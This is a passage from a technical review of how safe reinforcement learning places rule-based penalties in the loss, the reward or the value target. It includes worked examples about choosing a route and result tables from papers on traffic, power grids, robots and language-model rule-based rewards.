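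With yes/no rules the penalty vanishes, as explained above, and Chatterji and Acar prove that the loss then reduces to the ordinary temporal-difference loss. They also prove that an agent that stores its Q-values in a table will find the best safe policy, but they don't prove this for neural networks.

The proof for Q-learning takes the maximum in X over safe actions only, which Chatterji and Acar call a minor change of notation. The change matters a good deal in a program, because the shield never lets the agent try a forbidden action and so no experience corrects that action's Q-value. If all the real returns are around −10 and the untrained network gives a forbidden action in some state a value near 0, a maximum over all actions will keep picking that 0, and the agent will overrate every state leading to that state.

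Most of the multi-agent tests use rules about cooperation instead of danger. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn 5 each if both hunt the stag, while a player who hunts a hare earns 2 for certain. In Centipede, two players can let a shared pot grow for up to 50 rounds, but either can stop the game at any time and take the slightly larger share. Markov Stag-Hunt puts Stag-Hunt on a grid, where both agents must reach the stag at the same time for the hunt to succeed. The table shows average rewards after training, over five runs.

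| Game | Learning algorithm | No rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag-Hunt | PPO | 1.99 | 5.00 |
| Centipede | PPO | 42.83 | 100.50 |
| Centipede | Q-learning, occasional random moves | 34.70 | 100.50 |
| Centipede | Q-learning, softmax exploration | 30.10 | 100.50 |
| Markov Stag-Hunt, weak rules | PPO | 16.07 | 79.80 |
| Markov Stag-Hunt, strong rules | PPO | 16.07 | 393.07 |

These gains are large, but they are very little evidence about the penalty's effect. The Stag-Hunt rule forbids hunting hares and the Centipede rule forbids stopping, which leaves a single allowed action in each game. The shielded PPO agents in Centipede played to the last round from the start of training, before they could have learned anything. In Markov Stag-Hunt, the strong rules require an agent to walk towards the stag, wait beside it for a partner and then attack. The weak rules apply only once both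 agents are next to the stag. The sensors for these rules also output only yes or no, so there is little or nothing for the penalty to act on.

Another Stag-Hunt rule does use graded probabilities. It lowers the probability that an action is safe as the agent's recent rate of stag hunting moves further from 60 per cent. PPO agents with this rule hunted the stag 58 per cent of the time, whereas agents without rules almost always hunted hares. The penalty may have contributed here, but Chatterji and Acar don't run the shield without it.

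Chatterji and Acar also gave rules to only some of the five players in a game about contributing to a common fund. The players without rules also contributed more if they shared their networks with the others, even when contributing lowered their own reward. Chatterji and Acar attribute this to training signals that pass through the shared parameters. But their formulas don't produce such a signal for the actor, because with a single allowed action both π⁺ and P⁺(safe) are fixed at 1. Code that calculates the penalty from the unshielded policy would explain the result, as it would in Car Racing.

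The most direct test of the new temporal-difference loss uses a single agent in CartSafe, where a cart balances a pole and has to stay out of the left and right quarters of the track. Moving outwards becomes gradually less safe the further out the cart is, so the penalty is active. Chatterji and Acar trained agents for 500 episodes with α at 1 and 5, and found no significant difference in safety between these and unshielded agents. Nearly all the agents scored above 0.9, so the task was probably too easy to show a benefit.

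### A penalty that starts at a threshold

All of these terms push on the policy in every state where some risk or some distance from the target remains. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use a penalty that is zero until the expected danger passes a limit. Their agent switches the connections in a power grid, and its safety rules are limits on the voltage at each node and the load on each line. The actor loss is

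L_actor = L_SAC + β·max( 0, Q_c(s,a) − ε_c )

L_SAC is the loss of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the actor for high returns and high entropy. Q_c is a second critic's estimate of future violations, just as the first critic estimates future reward, and ε_c is the level the designer tolerates. If ε_c is 0.1, an action with a Q_c of 0.08 adds no penalty and one with 0.15 adds 0.05β. The penalty therefore leaves the actor free to choose among actions within the tolerated level. Because Q_c includes future violations, the term can also discourage an action that breaks no limit now but leads to an overload later.

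In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues isolated this part of the system by taking ACE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests actions to the agent, and replacing its soft actor-critic with their safety version.

| Grid | Method | Steps before failure | Overloads (%) | Voltage violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 nodes | ACE | 619 | 1.38 | 2.46 |
| 36 nodes | ACE with the safety version | 684 | 1.50 | 3.67 |
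| 118 nodes | ACE | 190 | 0.85 | 6.79 |
| 118 nodes | ACE with the safety version | 271 | 0.49 | 3.11 |

Both grids survived longer, but violations increased on the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety critic penalises some decisions too heavily there and is more useful on the larger grid, where the agent has more ways to go wrong.

In the paper, a sigmoid function keeps the output of Q_c between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues set ε_c to 1. The difference Q_c − ε_c is therefore always negative, so the penalty is always zero. If the program follows the paper, any effect of the safety version must come from something else, perhaps the layers that the two critics share, and the table would not be evidence about threshold penalties.

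### Choosing when to imitate a controller

Many buildings already have a rule-based controller for heating and cooling. *Rule-Based Policy Regularization for Reinforcement Learning-Based Building Control* (2023), an anonymous conference submission, describes RUBICON, a method in which the actor sometimes imitates such a controller. The controller raises both temperature settings by a degree if a room is too cold, lowers them by a degree if it is too warm, and uses fixed energy-saving values outside office hours.

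The actor outputs definite temperatures instead of probabilities, so the penalty is a squared difference:

L_actor = −w·Q(s,π(s)) + ξ·( π(s) − a*(s) )²

Here w keeps the first term on a steady scale and ξ is the penalty weight. The penalty is closely related to the KL penalty, because the KL divergence between two bell curves with the same fixed spread is also proportional to the squared difference between their means. The choice of a* is unusual. At each update of the actor, the critic estimates the average value, over a batch of states, of the rule-based controller's actions and of the actions of the policy that gathered the data. The actor then imitates whichever set has the higher average.

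RUBICON scored 40.7 per cent higher than comparable methods when it learned only from recorded data, and 49.7 per cent higher when it could interact with a simulated building. The score is a weighted sum of comfort and energy use, so these figures don't measure violations.

This way of choosing makes sense for comfort and energy, because the reward covers everything the controller is meant to achieve, and the agent can ignore the controller once it has found something better. It would work badly for a safety rule, because the critic estimates reward and people write safety rules mainly for dangers that the reward leaves out. If a batch contained only states like the left-turn example and the recorded policy made permitted turns, the actor would imitate the dangerous turn because it saves a minute.

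## The same penalty in the loss, the reward or the value target

The safety terms in the previous section are all part of a loss, so they change the agent's choices in the states where the program computes them and affect earlier decisions only indirectly. A designer can also subtract the same divergence from the reward, or from the value of the next state when the agent updates its value estimates. The penalty then counts towards the return, so the agent can learn to avoid situations where it would be likely to break a rule.

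### A choice between two routes

Suppose a delivery car can take either of two routes. The short route reaches a junction after 4 minutes. From there, a forbidden turn gets the car to its destination in 1 more minute, and an allowed turn gets it there in 5 more minutes. The long route takes 8 minutes, and no rule applies on it. The three trips therefore take 5, 9 and 8 minutes, and the long route is the fastest legal one.

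*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with the same structure. An unsafe path returns 3, a safe path that branches off it returns 1, and a separate safe path returns 2. An agent trained on reward alone starts down the path that returns 3. If an override then blocks the unsafe step, the agent gets 1 instead of 2, because it made its first choice without considering the rule.

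For the car, let π₂ be the probability of the allowed turn at the junction. The rule target gives that turn probability 1, so the forward KL is D = −ln π₂. The reward is minus the travel time, with no discounting. The table shows what the agent learns to do under each of two penalty weights.

| Where the penalty goes | λ = 2 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's loss | Short route, forbidden turn on half the trips | Long route |
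| Q-learning loss | Short route, forbidden turn every time | Short route, allowed turn |
| Reward, actor-critic agent | Long route | Long route |
| Reward, Q-learning agent | Short route, forbidden turn every time | Long route |
| Value target, actor-critic agent | Long route | Long route |

When the penalty is in the actor's loss and λ = 2, the sum of expected time and penalty at the junction is lowest at π₂ = 0.5. The critic counts only minutes, so it values the junction at −3 and the short route at −7, which is better than the long route's −8. With λ = 8, the actor always makes the allowed turn, so the critic values the short route at −9 and the agent switches to the long one. It switches only because the allowed turn is slow. If that turn took 3 minutes, the agent would correctly keep the short route and follow the rule.

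**Q-learning loss.** Under the assumptions of the SafeLight example (equal sampling, τ = 1 and a term that is always on), λ = 8 gives the forbidden turn a value of −3.42 and the allowed one −2.58. The agent obeys the rule but estimates that the short route takes 6.58 minutes, when it takes 9. No value of λ corrects this, because the term lowers one value by as much as it raises the other. The two always add up to −6, so the higher one is never below −3 and the agent's estimate for the short route never exceeds 7 minutes. The error shrinks if the agent takes its first choice at the junction 95 per cent of the time. With λ = 8 the estimate is then 8.68 minutes, and the agent takes the long route.

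**Reward.** The program subtracts λD from the reward whenever the car makes the forbidden turn. If it subtracted the same amount after either turn, the deduction would cancel out when the actor compared the two turns, and the agent would learn to avoid the junction without learning which turn to make there.

Even when the deduction applies only to the forbidden turn, the actor-critic agent learns little about the turn. Suppose it starts with π₂ = 0.5 and λ = 2. The forbidden turn loses 1 + 2·0.69 = 2.39 in reward, still less than 5, so π₂ falls and the penalty grows. When π₂ reaches about 0.27, the short route loses as much reward as the long one and the agent switches. It then stops training at the junction, where its policy still favours the forbidden turn by almost three to one. If roadworks later close the long route, the car will probably break the rule.

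The Q-learning agent needs a larger weight because it always takes the turn with the higher value. At λ = 2 the forbidden turn is worth −3.85, so the short route comes to 7.85 minutes and is still narrowly the better choice. At λ = 8 the forbidden turn is worth −5.33, so the agent takes the long route. The allowed turn keeps its true value of −5 in both cases because the program never changes the reward for that turn.

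**Value target.** The program can instead leave the reward alone and subtract the penalty when it estimates what the next state is worth:

y = r + γ·( average of Q(s′,a′) under π − λ·D(s′) )

The actor's loss contains the penalty too. At λ = 2 the actor again converges to π₂ = 0.5, but the junction is now worth −3 − 2·0.69 = −4.39. This makes the short route worth −8.39, so the agent avoids it. This placement also fails if λ is too small. At λ = 1 the short route is worth −7.39, so the agent takes it and makes the forbidden turn three times out of four.

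A penalty adds up over time whether it is in the reward or the value target. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that without discounting, the sum over states of the agent's divergences from its reference equals the divergence between whole trajectories. An agent that departs slightly from its reference at each of a hundred steps is therefore penalised for all hundred departures. A reward stored in replay memory contains the divergence from when it was recorded, whereas the program recomputes the value target at every update, which keeps the penalty current.

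These calculations fit the SafeLight results, in which the reward version had fewer collisions than the loss version, although Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Ethics shaping: a divergence in the reward

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compare the agent with a human policy estimated from recorded behaviour. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do, so the recordings need not show anyone performing the agent's task. The program adds the following amount to the task reward:

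- −c_n·KL(π||π_human), if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it;
- +c_p·KL(π||π_human), if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people usually take it;
- zero in all other cases.

Two thresholds define "almost never" and "usually", and c_n and c_p are weights. Because these conditions depend on the action, the penalty can differ between a good action and a bad one in the same state. Its size still depends on the whole distribution, so a rare harmful action receives a larger penalty if the agent also differs from people in how often it takes harmless ones. The reward also changes as the agent learns. A penalty disappears once the agent is no more likely than people to take the action, and the task reward can then make the action more likely again.

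Wu and Lin tested the method on three small tasks with SARSA. In one, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It loses 1 point per step and gains 20 at the end. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying, and the task reward doesn't depend on how the robot treats them. The robot should comfort the crying babies and avoid running into the others.

With the added reward, the agent improved at both and comforted more babies than the simulated people did. The simulated people responded only to babies next to them, while the agent's return included bonuses from later in the trip, so it could plan a route past several crying babies. A term in an actor's loss could teach the agent to turn towards a baby beside it, but would not reward it for choosing a route that passes more of them.

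In the second task, a car on a busy road hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in reward or collisions. In the third, it rescued many more elderly people stranded in traffic but earned slightly less task reward, because reaching them required extra lane changes.

Wu and Lin generated all of the synthetic "human" data from random walks that obeyed ethical rules, with a 95 per cent chance of following the rules about babies. The experiments show that an agent can learn from a distribution based on written rules, but they don't test whether real recordings of people contain the same information.

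### System III: a reward for satisfying a formula

Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023) argue in *System III* against putting constraints in the loss, because this can require a lot of engineering for each domain and because earlier methods of this kind need too many samples when the agent must behave safely while it learns. A reward term leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so designers can add it to any existing method.

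Their system uses a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then checks the prediction against a logical formula, such as "the distance to every hazard is at least this large". The agent gets an extra reward of 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't, with no divergence involved. Checking the predicted state can catch an action that looks harmless by itself but brings the agent too close to a hazard, provided the prediction is accurate, which it often won't be early in training.

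A bonus for safe states also has a different effect from a penalty for unsafe ones when trips can vary in length. In the route example, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each minute. A bonus of 1 for every safe minute would cancel this, and the agent would have no reason to prefer an 8-minute trip to an 80-minute one if both were safe throughout.

Barez and colleagues tested three simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with obstacles, using three random seeds per environment. Averaged over the robots and two kinds of obstacle course, System III satisfied its constraints 95 per cent of the time, with a normalised return of 0.75. PPO trained without the constraints satisfied them only 17 per cent of the time, with a return of 1.00. The best alternative was TRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, with an automatically adjusted penalty, which satisfied them 84 per cent of the time,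 with a return of 0.61.

The published averages for PPO with an adjusted penalty are a return of 0.15 and 83 per cent satisfaction, but the results for the individual robots average 0.53 and 65 per cent. System III had the highest satisfaction by either set of figures.

These tests provide little support for the argument against the loss, because none of the competing methods used a loss term built from the same formula. Barez and colleagues also ignored the environment's own reward in Safety Gym and wrote closeness to the goal into the formula instead. The results therefore can't show how a reward for safety competes with a separate reward for the task.

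### Safe-Support Q-learning: a divergence in the value target

Lim and colleagues change the target that a Q-learning agent learns from. Their reference is the smoothed safe policy p̃, and they use reverse KL:

y = r + γ·max over π of { Σ_a π(a)·Q(s′,a) − λ·KL(π||p̃) }

The maximum covers every possible distribution over the actions in the next state. To find it, Lim and colleagues set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero and use a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1. The result is the policy given earlier, π(a) ∝ p̃(a)·exp(Q(s′,a)/λ), and substituting it into the target gives

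y = r + γλ·ln Σ_a p̃(a)·exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary Q-learning target, which takes the maximum over actions. For very large λ, it becomes the average Q-value under the safe policy. Lim and colleagues prove that each round of updates shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of Q-values to at most γ times its previous size, so there is exactly one solution. The policy derived from that solution maximises the discounted sum of reward minus λ·KL.

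In the route example with λ = 2, if p̃ gives the forbidden turn a probability of 0.01, the junction's value is about −4.9. This combines 4.7 minutes of expected travel with a penalty of 0.2, so an engineer could no longer read the value as a travel time. Unlike the distortion in SafeLight, this change follows a definite objective and makes the junction look worse instead of better.

The target also helps with untried actions, whose Q-values experience never corrects. Lim and colleagues face this problem, as SMARL does, because they gather data only with the safe policy. If the forbidden turn still has its starting value of 0, an ordinary maximum makes the short route seem to take 4 minutes. With λ = 2, the new target gives the junction a value of −4.79, because p̃ gives the untried turn very little weight. With λ = 0.5 the value is −2.30, so a small λ leaves much of the overestimate in place.

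Lim and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with five random seeds each. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid with holes and gets a reward of 1 at the goal. The safe policy never steps into a hole and prefers the best paths. The new method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning on the same data, and gave lower values to squares near the holes. This task is a mild test of the problem with untried actions because rewards are never negative, so an untouched value of 0 is already the lowest possible.

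In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. The safe policy imitated a conventional controller. With two discrete actions, the new method reached the best possible score, while most alternatives failed or were unstable. The pole usually tilted less under the new method than under alternatives with similar scores.

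Its Q-values also closely matched the returns that the agents earned. Since the values include penalties, this suggests that the penalties were small, either because λ was low or because the learned policy stayed close to the controller.

The method did worse with continuous actions when it had to estimate the safe policy from recordings. The agents were safe but too cautious and scored low, and the Q-values no longer matched the returns. Lim and colleagues blame the inaccurate estimate. A written rule avoids this source of error, although it only specifies which actions are allowed, not how often to take each one.

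Kalweit and colleagues use a version with no weight. Their target takes the maximum over allowed actions only, so in the route example the junction is worth exactly −5 and the agent takes the long route. They compared this method with Q-learning that had an infinite penalty in the reward for entering an unsafe state. On small decision trees, their method needed 25 per cent fewer samples with one tempting unsafe branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. The agent didn't have to discover each danger by experience, because the rule already excluded unsafe actions from the target. For a yes/no rule that a program can check in the next state, this method is simpler than a KL penalty.

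Few experiments compare placements while keeping everything else the same. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) made such a comparison in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using four simulated robots that learned only from recorded data. They penalised divergence from the policy that had produced the data, either in the actor's loss alone or in the value target as well. Including the penalty in the target usually gave slightly better returns. The policies that produced the data were only partly trained and deliberately noisy, and the study did not measure violations, so it is weak evidence about which placement is safer. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) still uses the simpler version, adding its imitation penalty to the actor's loss and leaving the critic's unchanged.

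### Written rules as rewards for language models

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. Rules about responses rarely forbid a particular token. For example, the rule "A refusal should contain a short apology" describes the finished text, so it is hard to turn into a target for the next token. A reward can instead score the whole response at the end.

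At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divide the rules into simple statements, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response is judgmental". A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ_i that each statement is true. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i·φ_i

R_helpful comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgments of which responses are most helpful. To fit the weights w_i, Mu and colleagues generate several responses to each request and use the rules to rank them. The fitting penalises weights that give a better response less than 1 point more than a worse one. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

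Members of the research team then judged responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each one. The F1 score in the table combines the other two columns.

| Training | No unsafe content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

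The model trained on human safety data was the safest, but it refused 15 per cent of the harmless requests. The rule-based rewards avoided most of those refusals but allowed some unsafe responses. They scored only 1.3 points higher than helpfulness data alone, and the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The benefit was clearer on real user conversations from the WildChat dataset, where the share of responses without unsafe content rose from 69 to 96 per cent. That measurement used the grader's own statements, but two independent moderation tools also showed large gains.

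The rules enter this reward as scores, and the reward has no term for divergence from a rule target. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a KL penalty, but for a different purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty compares the policy with a reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning, to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used an early version in Q-learning for chatbots, adding log p − log π to the reward at each word, where p is the pretrained model's probability for that word.

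A penalty for moving away from the reference model can weaken the effect of the rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best policy under this penalty as the reference model tilted towards high-reward responses, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. Here R is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives an unacceptable response 10 per cent of the time, and the rules lower the reward for that response by 3. The trained model still gives it 0.55 per cent of the time with β = 1, and 2.4 per cent with β = 2.

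*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) similarly concludes that making bad outputs rarer must reduce the average return somewhat when the reward includes a KL penalty and training has nearly converged. Its method, RePULSe, produced fewer bad outputs than a baseline with a similar return, so a better method can make this reduction smaller but not eliminate it.

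Developers have also changed where they put the reference penalty. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), early work on language models subtracted it from the reward, an influential method moved it into the loss in 2024, and some researchers argued in 2025 for dropping it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that the reward and loss versions are not equivalent. The reward version typically uses the log ratio for only the token the model sampled, whereas a full KL divergence averages over every token it could have sampled.

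The difference shown in the route example applies here too. Suppose a model opens its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure, here are the steps". Those words are harmless, but they make a harmful continuation much more likely. Penalizing the harmful continuation in the reward also lowers the return of the opening, so the model learns to begin differently. A loss term computed only at the harmful tokens would leave the opening as likely as before, except for changes that spread through the network's shared parameters.

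## How heavily to weigh the safety term

Whether the penalty goes into the loss, the reward or the value target, someone has to choose λ. For reverse KL, a formula shows what the choice does. Take a single decision in which action a is worth Q(a), and look for the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π||p)

At the maximum, Q(a) − λ·ln( π(a)/p(a) ) has the same value for every action, because otherwise moving a little probability from one action to another would help. Solving for π gives the policy that Lim and colleagues use in Safe-Support Q-learning:

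π(a) = p(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b p(b)·exp(Q(b)/λ)

With two actions, the odds are easier to read:

π(forbidden)/π(allowed) = ( p(forbidden)/p(allowed) )·exp(gap/λ)

The gap is how much more reward the forbidden action brings than the allowed one. Suppose the smoothed target gives the forbidden action a probability of 0.01 and the allowed one 0.99, and breaking the rule saves one minute, so the gap is 1. At λ = 1, the odds of breaking the rule are 0.0101·2.72 = 0.027, so the agent breaks it 2.7 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.2, the odds are 0.0101·148 = 1.50, so the agent breaks it 60 per cent of the time.

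| λ | Forbidden action, gap of 1 | Forbidden action, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 2.7% |

When the gap is 1, reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 turns an agent that mostly obeys the rule into one that almost never does. Raising λ above 1 achieves little, because even with an infinite weight the forbidden action would keep the 1 per cent probability assigned by smoothing.

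### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

Only the ratio of the gap to λ appears in the formula, so λ has the same units as the reward. If a programmer starts counting delay in seconds instead of minutes, a gap of 1 becomes 60, and λ has to be 60 times larger to have the same effect. The gap also depends on the discount factor γ. An action that saves one minute at every later step is worth 10 minutes with γ = 0.9 and 100 with γ = 0.99.

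Dividing all rewards by their typical size solves the problem with units but not the one in the SafeLight example, where a weight that works at a quiet junction can fail at a busy one. If the gap is 1 at the quiet junction and 5 at the busy one, λ = 1 gives violation rates of 2.7 per cent and 60 per cent, respectively.

With this target, λ must be at least 0.61 times the gap to keep the probability of a violation at or below 5 per cent, and at least 1.42 times the gap to keep it at or below 2 per cent. The designer would have to use the largest gap across all states where the rule applies, which nobody knows before training.

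Setting λ very high as a precaution also has a drawback, because it makes the agent nearly indifferent to delay while adding almost no safety. Suppose the target treats two allowed phases as equal, and one of them saves a minute. The agent picks the faster phase 88 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5, but only 52 per cent of the time at λ = 10.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that a large enough penalty makes an agent approximately safe. Their penalty applies to reaching failure states, such as falling off a cliff, and not to a divergence from a rule target. The agent maximises

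expected return + τ·entropy − k·risk

Here k is the size of the penalty, and risk is a discounted count of failures. The entropy weight is written τ because the best policy is a softmax with temperature τ.

A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure from there forever. For any tolerances δ and ε above zero, the theorem guarantees a finite threshold k*. For every k above k*, the best policy gives each action that leads from a viable state to an unviable one a probability of at most δ. Its probabilities for the other actions in viable states differ by less than ε from those of the best policy that never fails.

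The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and an entropy weight above zero. It applies to the exact optimum, which a neural network only approximates.

Safety is only approximate because a softmax never gives an action zero probability. Earlier work showed that, without the entropy term, a large enough finite penalty enforces safety exactly. Massiani and colleagues recover part of this result by showing that an agent that always takes the most probable action is completely safe if δ is small enough. Engineers often deploy trained agents this way.

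A single decision with two actions shows how the threshold behaves. To push the forbidden action's probability down to δ, the penalty must be

k = gap + τ·ln( (1 − δ)/δ )

For a gap of 1 and δ = 0.01, the required penalty rises from 5.6 at temperature τ = 1 to 24 at τ = 5. Massiani and colleagues likewise found, in a small grid world with a cliff, that raising the temperature eventually makes any fixed penalty too small.

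The threshold also depends on how late the penalty arrives. If a car can no longer stop but takes 20 steps to crash, then with γ = 0.9 the agent discounts the penalty to 12 per cent of its size, and k has to be about eight times larger. An earlier penalty lowers the threshold. This favours written rules, which can penalise the action that makes the crash inevitable rather than the crash itself.

The theorem shows that k* exists but doesn't give its size. Massiani and colleagues note that a very high penalty can make training numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the values. They used a penalty of 90 for a pendulum and 500 for a hopping robot. The theorem also doesn't apply to reverse KL with a smoothed target, where no λ can reduce the probability of a violation below what the target allows.

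### A constant found by search

The simplest procedure is to train several agents at each weight in a range, measure reward and violations separately, and keep the smallest weight that meets the safety requirement. Each weight needs its own training runs, and the agents with low weights will break the rules, so the search is best done in a simulator.

Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tried seven weights on networks that learn from recorded trajectories. A Trajectory Transformer predicts states, actions and rewards one piece at a time, as a language model predicts words. A Decision Transformer chooses actions to match a requested return. The loss is

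L = α·L_logic + (1 − α)·L_data

L_data measures how badly the network predicts the recordings. For L_logic, the network generates trajectories, and a program passes each through an automaton that tracks whether the rule still holds. L_logic is the semantic loss for whole trajectories instead of single actions. In the notation used here, λ equals α/(1 − α), so α = 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4.

The agents crossed a grid with bombs, walls and goals. One rule was "never enter a bomb cell", and a stricter one was "never enter a bomb cell and eventually reach a goal". The table compares results without the logic term to results with the best weight for each rule, over three runs.

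| Network and rule | α | Rule satisfied | Goal reached | Bomb hit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, avoid bombs | 0 | 0.353 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs | 0.8 | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.470 | −0.792 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.647 | −0.929 |
| Trajectory, avoid bombs and reach goal | 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.650 | −0.903 |
| Decision, avoid bombs | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.460 |
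| Decision, avoid bombs | 0.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.780 |

With the simpler rule, small weights did not help the Trajectory Transformer, and at the best weight the agent still hit a bomb in 47 per cent of episodes. With the stricter rule, the best α was 0.1. The two best weights differ by a factor of 36 in terms of λ, although the grid and the type of network are the same. At α = 0.1, the agent hit bombs as often as before and satisfied the rule more often only because it reached the goal more often.

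The Decision Transformer's behavior changed abruptly as α increased. Up to α = 0.4 it always hit a bomb, at 0.6 it avoided the bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided the bombs and reached a goal. The networks always output the most probable next piece, so the loss can shift probabilities for a long time before it changes any action. A designer who stopped the search at 0.4 would have concluded that the logic term was useless.

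This experiment favours the logic term in two ways. Ansarifard and colleagues compare the best of seven weights with a single attempt at the baseline. Hitting a bomb also lowers the reward, so the rule and the reward mostly agree, and the experiment is weak evidence about rules that reduce reward when followed.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) used two tasks in which the target path breaks a safety limit. In one, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the other, a quadrotor drone must stay below a 3-metre ceiling while flying a loop that rises above it. As baselines for their method, PS2-RL, they trained soft actor-critic agents with either a low or a high penalty. The table shows results from ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The next subsection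 covers the multiplier in the third and seventh rows.

| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Position error (m) | Worst violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 8.12 |
| Vehicle | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 0 |
| Vehicle | Adjusted multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| Vehicle | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Drone | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Drone | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 | 0.004 |
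| Drone | Adjusted multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 | 1.79 |
| Drone | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 | 0 |

With the high penalty, the vehicle never left its lane, and the drone exceeded the ceiling in roughly 10 of 10,000 episodes, by 4 millimetres at most. The penalty doubled the vehicle's position error. It raised the drone's error by only 14 per cent, and the drone's confidence intervals overlap.

PS2-RL passes every action through a layer that moves it to the nearest action from which a backup controller can still recover. The layer needs a model of the dynamics, which the penalty does not. The PS2-RL vehicle was as safe as the one with the high penalty and had half the position error, so the high-penalty agent was staying further from the limit than it had to. The comparison included only two penalty sizes, and a medium one might have done better than both.

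### A multiplier that follows the violations

A designer can also state how many violations are acceptable and let a program find the weight. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-SAFE*, give the usual objective for this, which for a single constraint is

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J_R − λ·( J_C − d ) }

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C the expected total cost of violations and d the limit on that cost. During training, the program alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting the Lagrange multiplier λ:

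λ ← max( 0, λ + η·( J_C − d ) )

The step size η sets how fast the weight moves.

The same update can control the weight of a KL term. In the two-action example with a gap of 1, a limit of 5 per cent, η = 1 and a starting weight of 0.2, the agent at first breaks the rule 60 per cent of the time. This is 0.55 above the limit, so λ rises to 0.75. Violations drop to 3.7 per cent, and λ then falls slowly and settles at 0.61. With a gap of 5, it would settle at 3.03. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to know the gap. A limit below 1 per cent would be impossible to meet with this target, so λ would grow forever.

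An agent that always takes its highest-rated action may not settle. If the multiplier λ applies directly to a cost of 1 for the forbidden action, the agent always breaks the rule when λ is below 1 and never does when λ is above 1, so no weight makes it break the rule 5 per cent of the time. Instead, λ keeps moving above and below 1 and the agent switches back and forth. The average over training can therefore meet the limit even if the final agent breaks the rule every time.

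The multiplier also starts to rise only after violations have happened, so it does little to protect an agent early in training. In Yun and colleagues' experiments, it was much less safe than the high constant penalty even after training. The comparison may be a little unfair, because a limit on average cost can allow a few violations per episode, whereas the table counts an episode as unsafe if it has any violation.

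### A weight that fades as the agent becomes safe

A constant weight can hold back an agent that has outgrown its guide. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, therefore tie the weight to the agent's current safety. Their method, SaGui, has two agents. The guide trains first, in a simulator or laboratory where accidents do no harm. It learns from a safety cost and a small reward for moving around, without knowing the later task. The student then learns the real task with the reward

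r + ω·ln( π_guide(a|s)/π(a|s) )

The added part averages to −ω·KL(π||π_guide) over the student's actions, which makes it a reverse KL penalty in the reward. SaGui sets ω equal to the Lagrange multiplier for the safety limit. The multiplier rises when the student is unsafe, so the pull towards the guide strengthens until the student is safe and then weakens.

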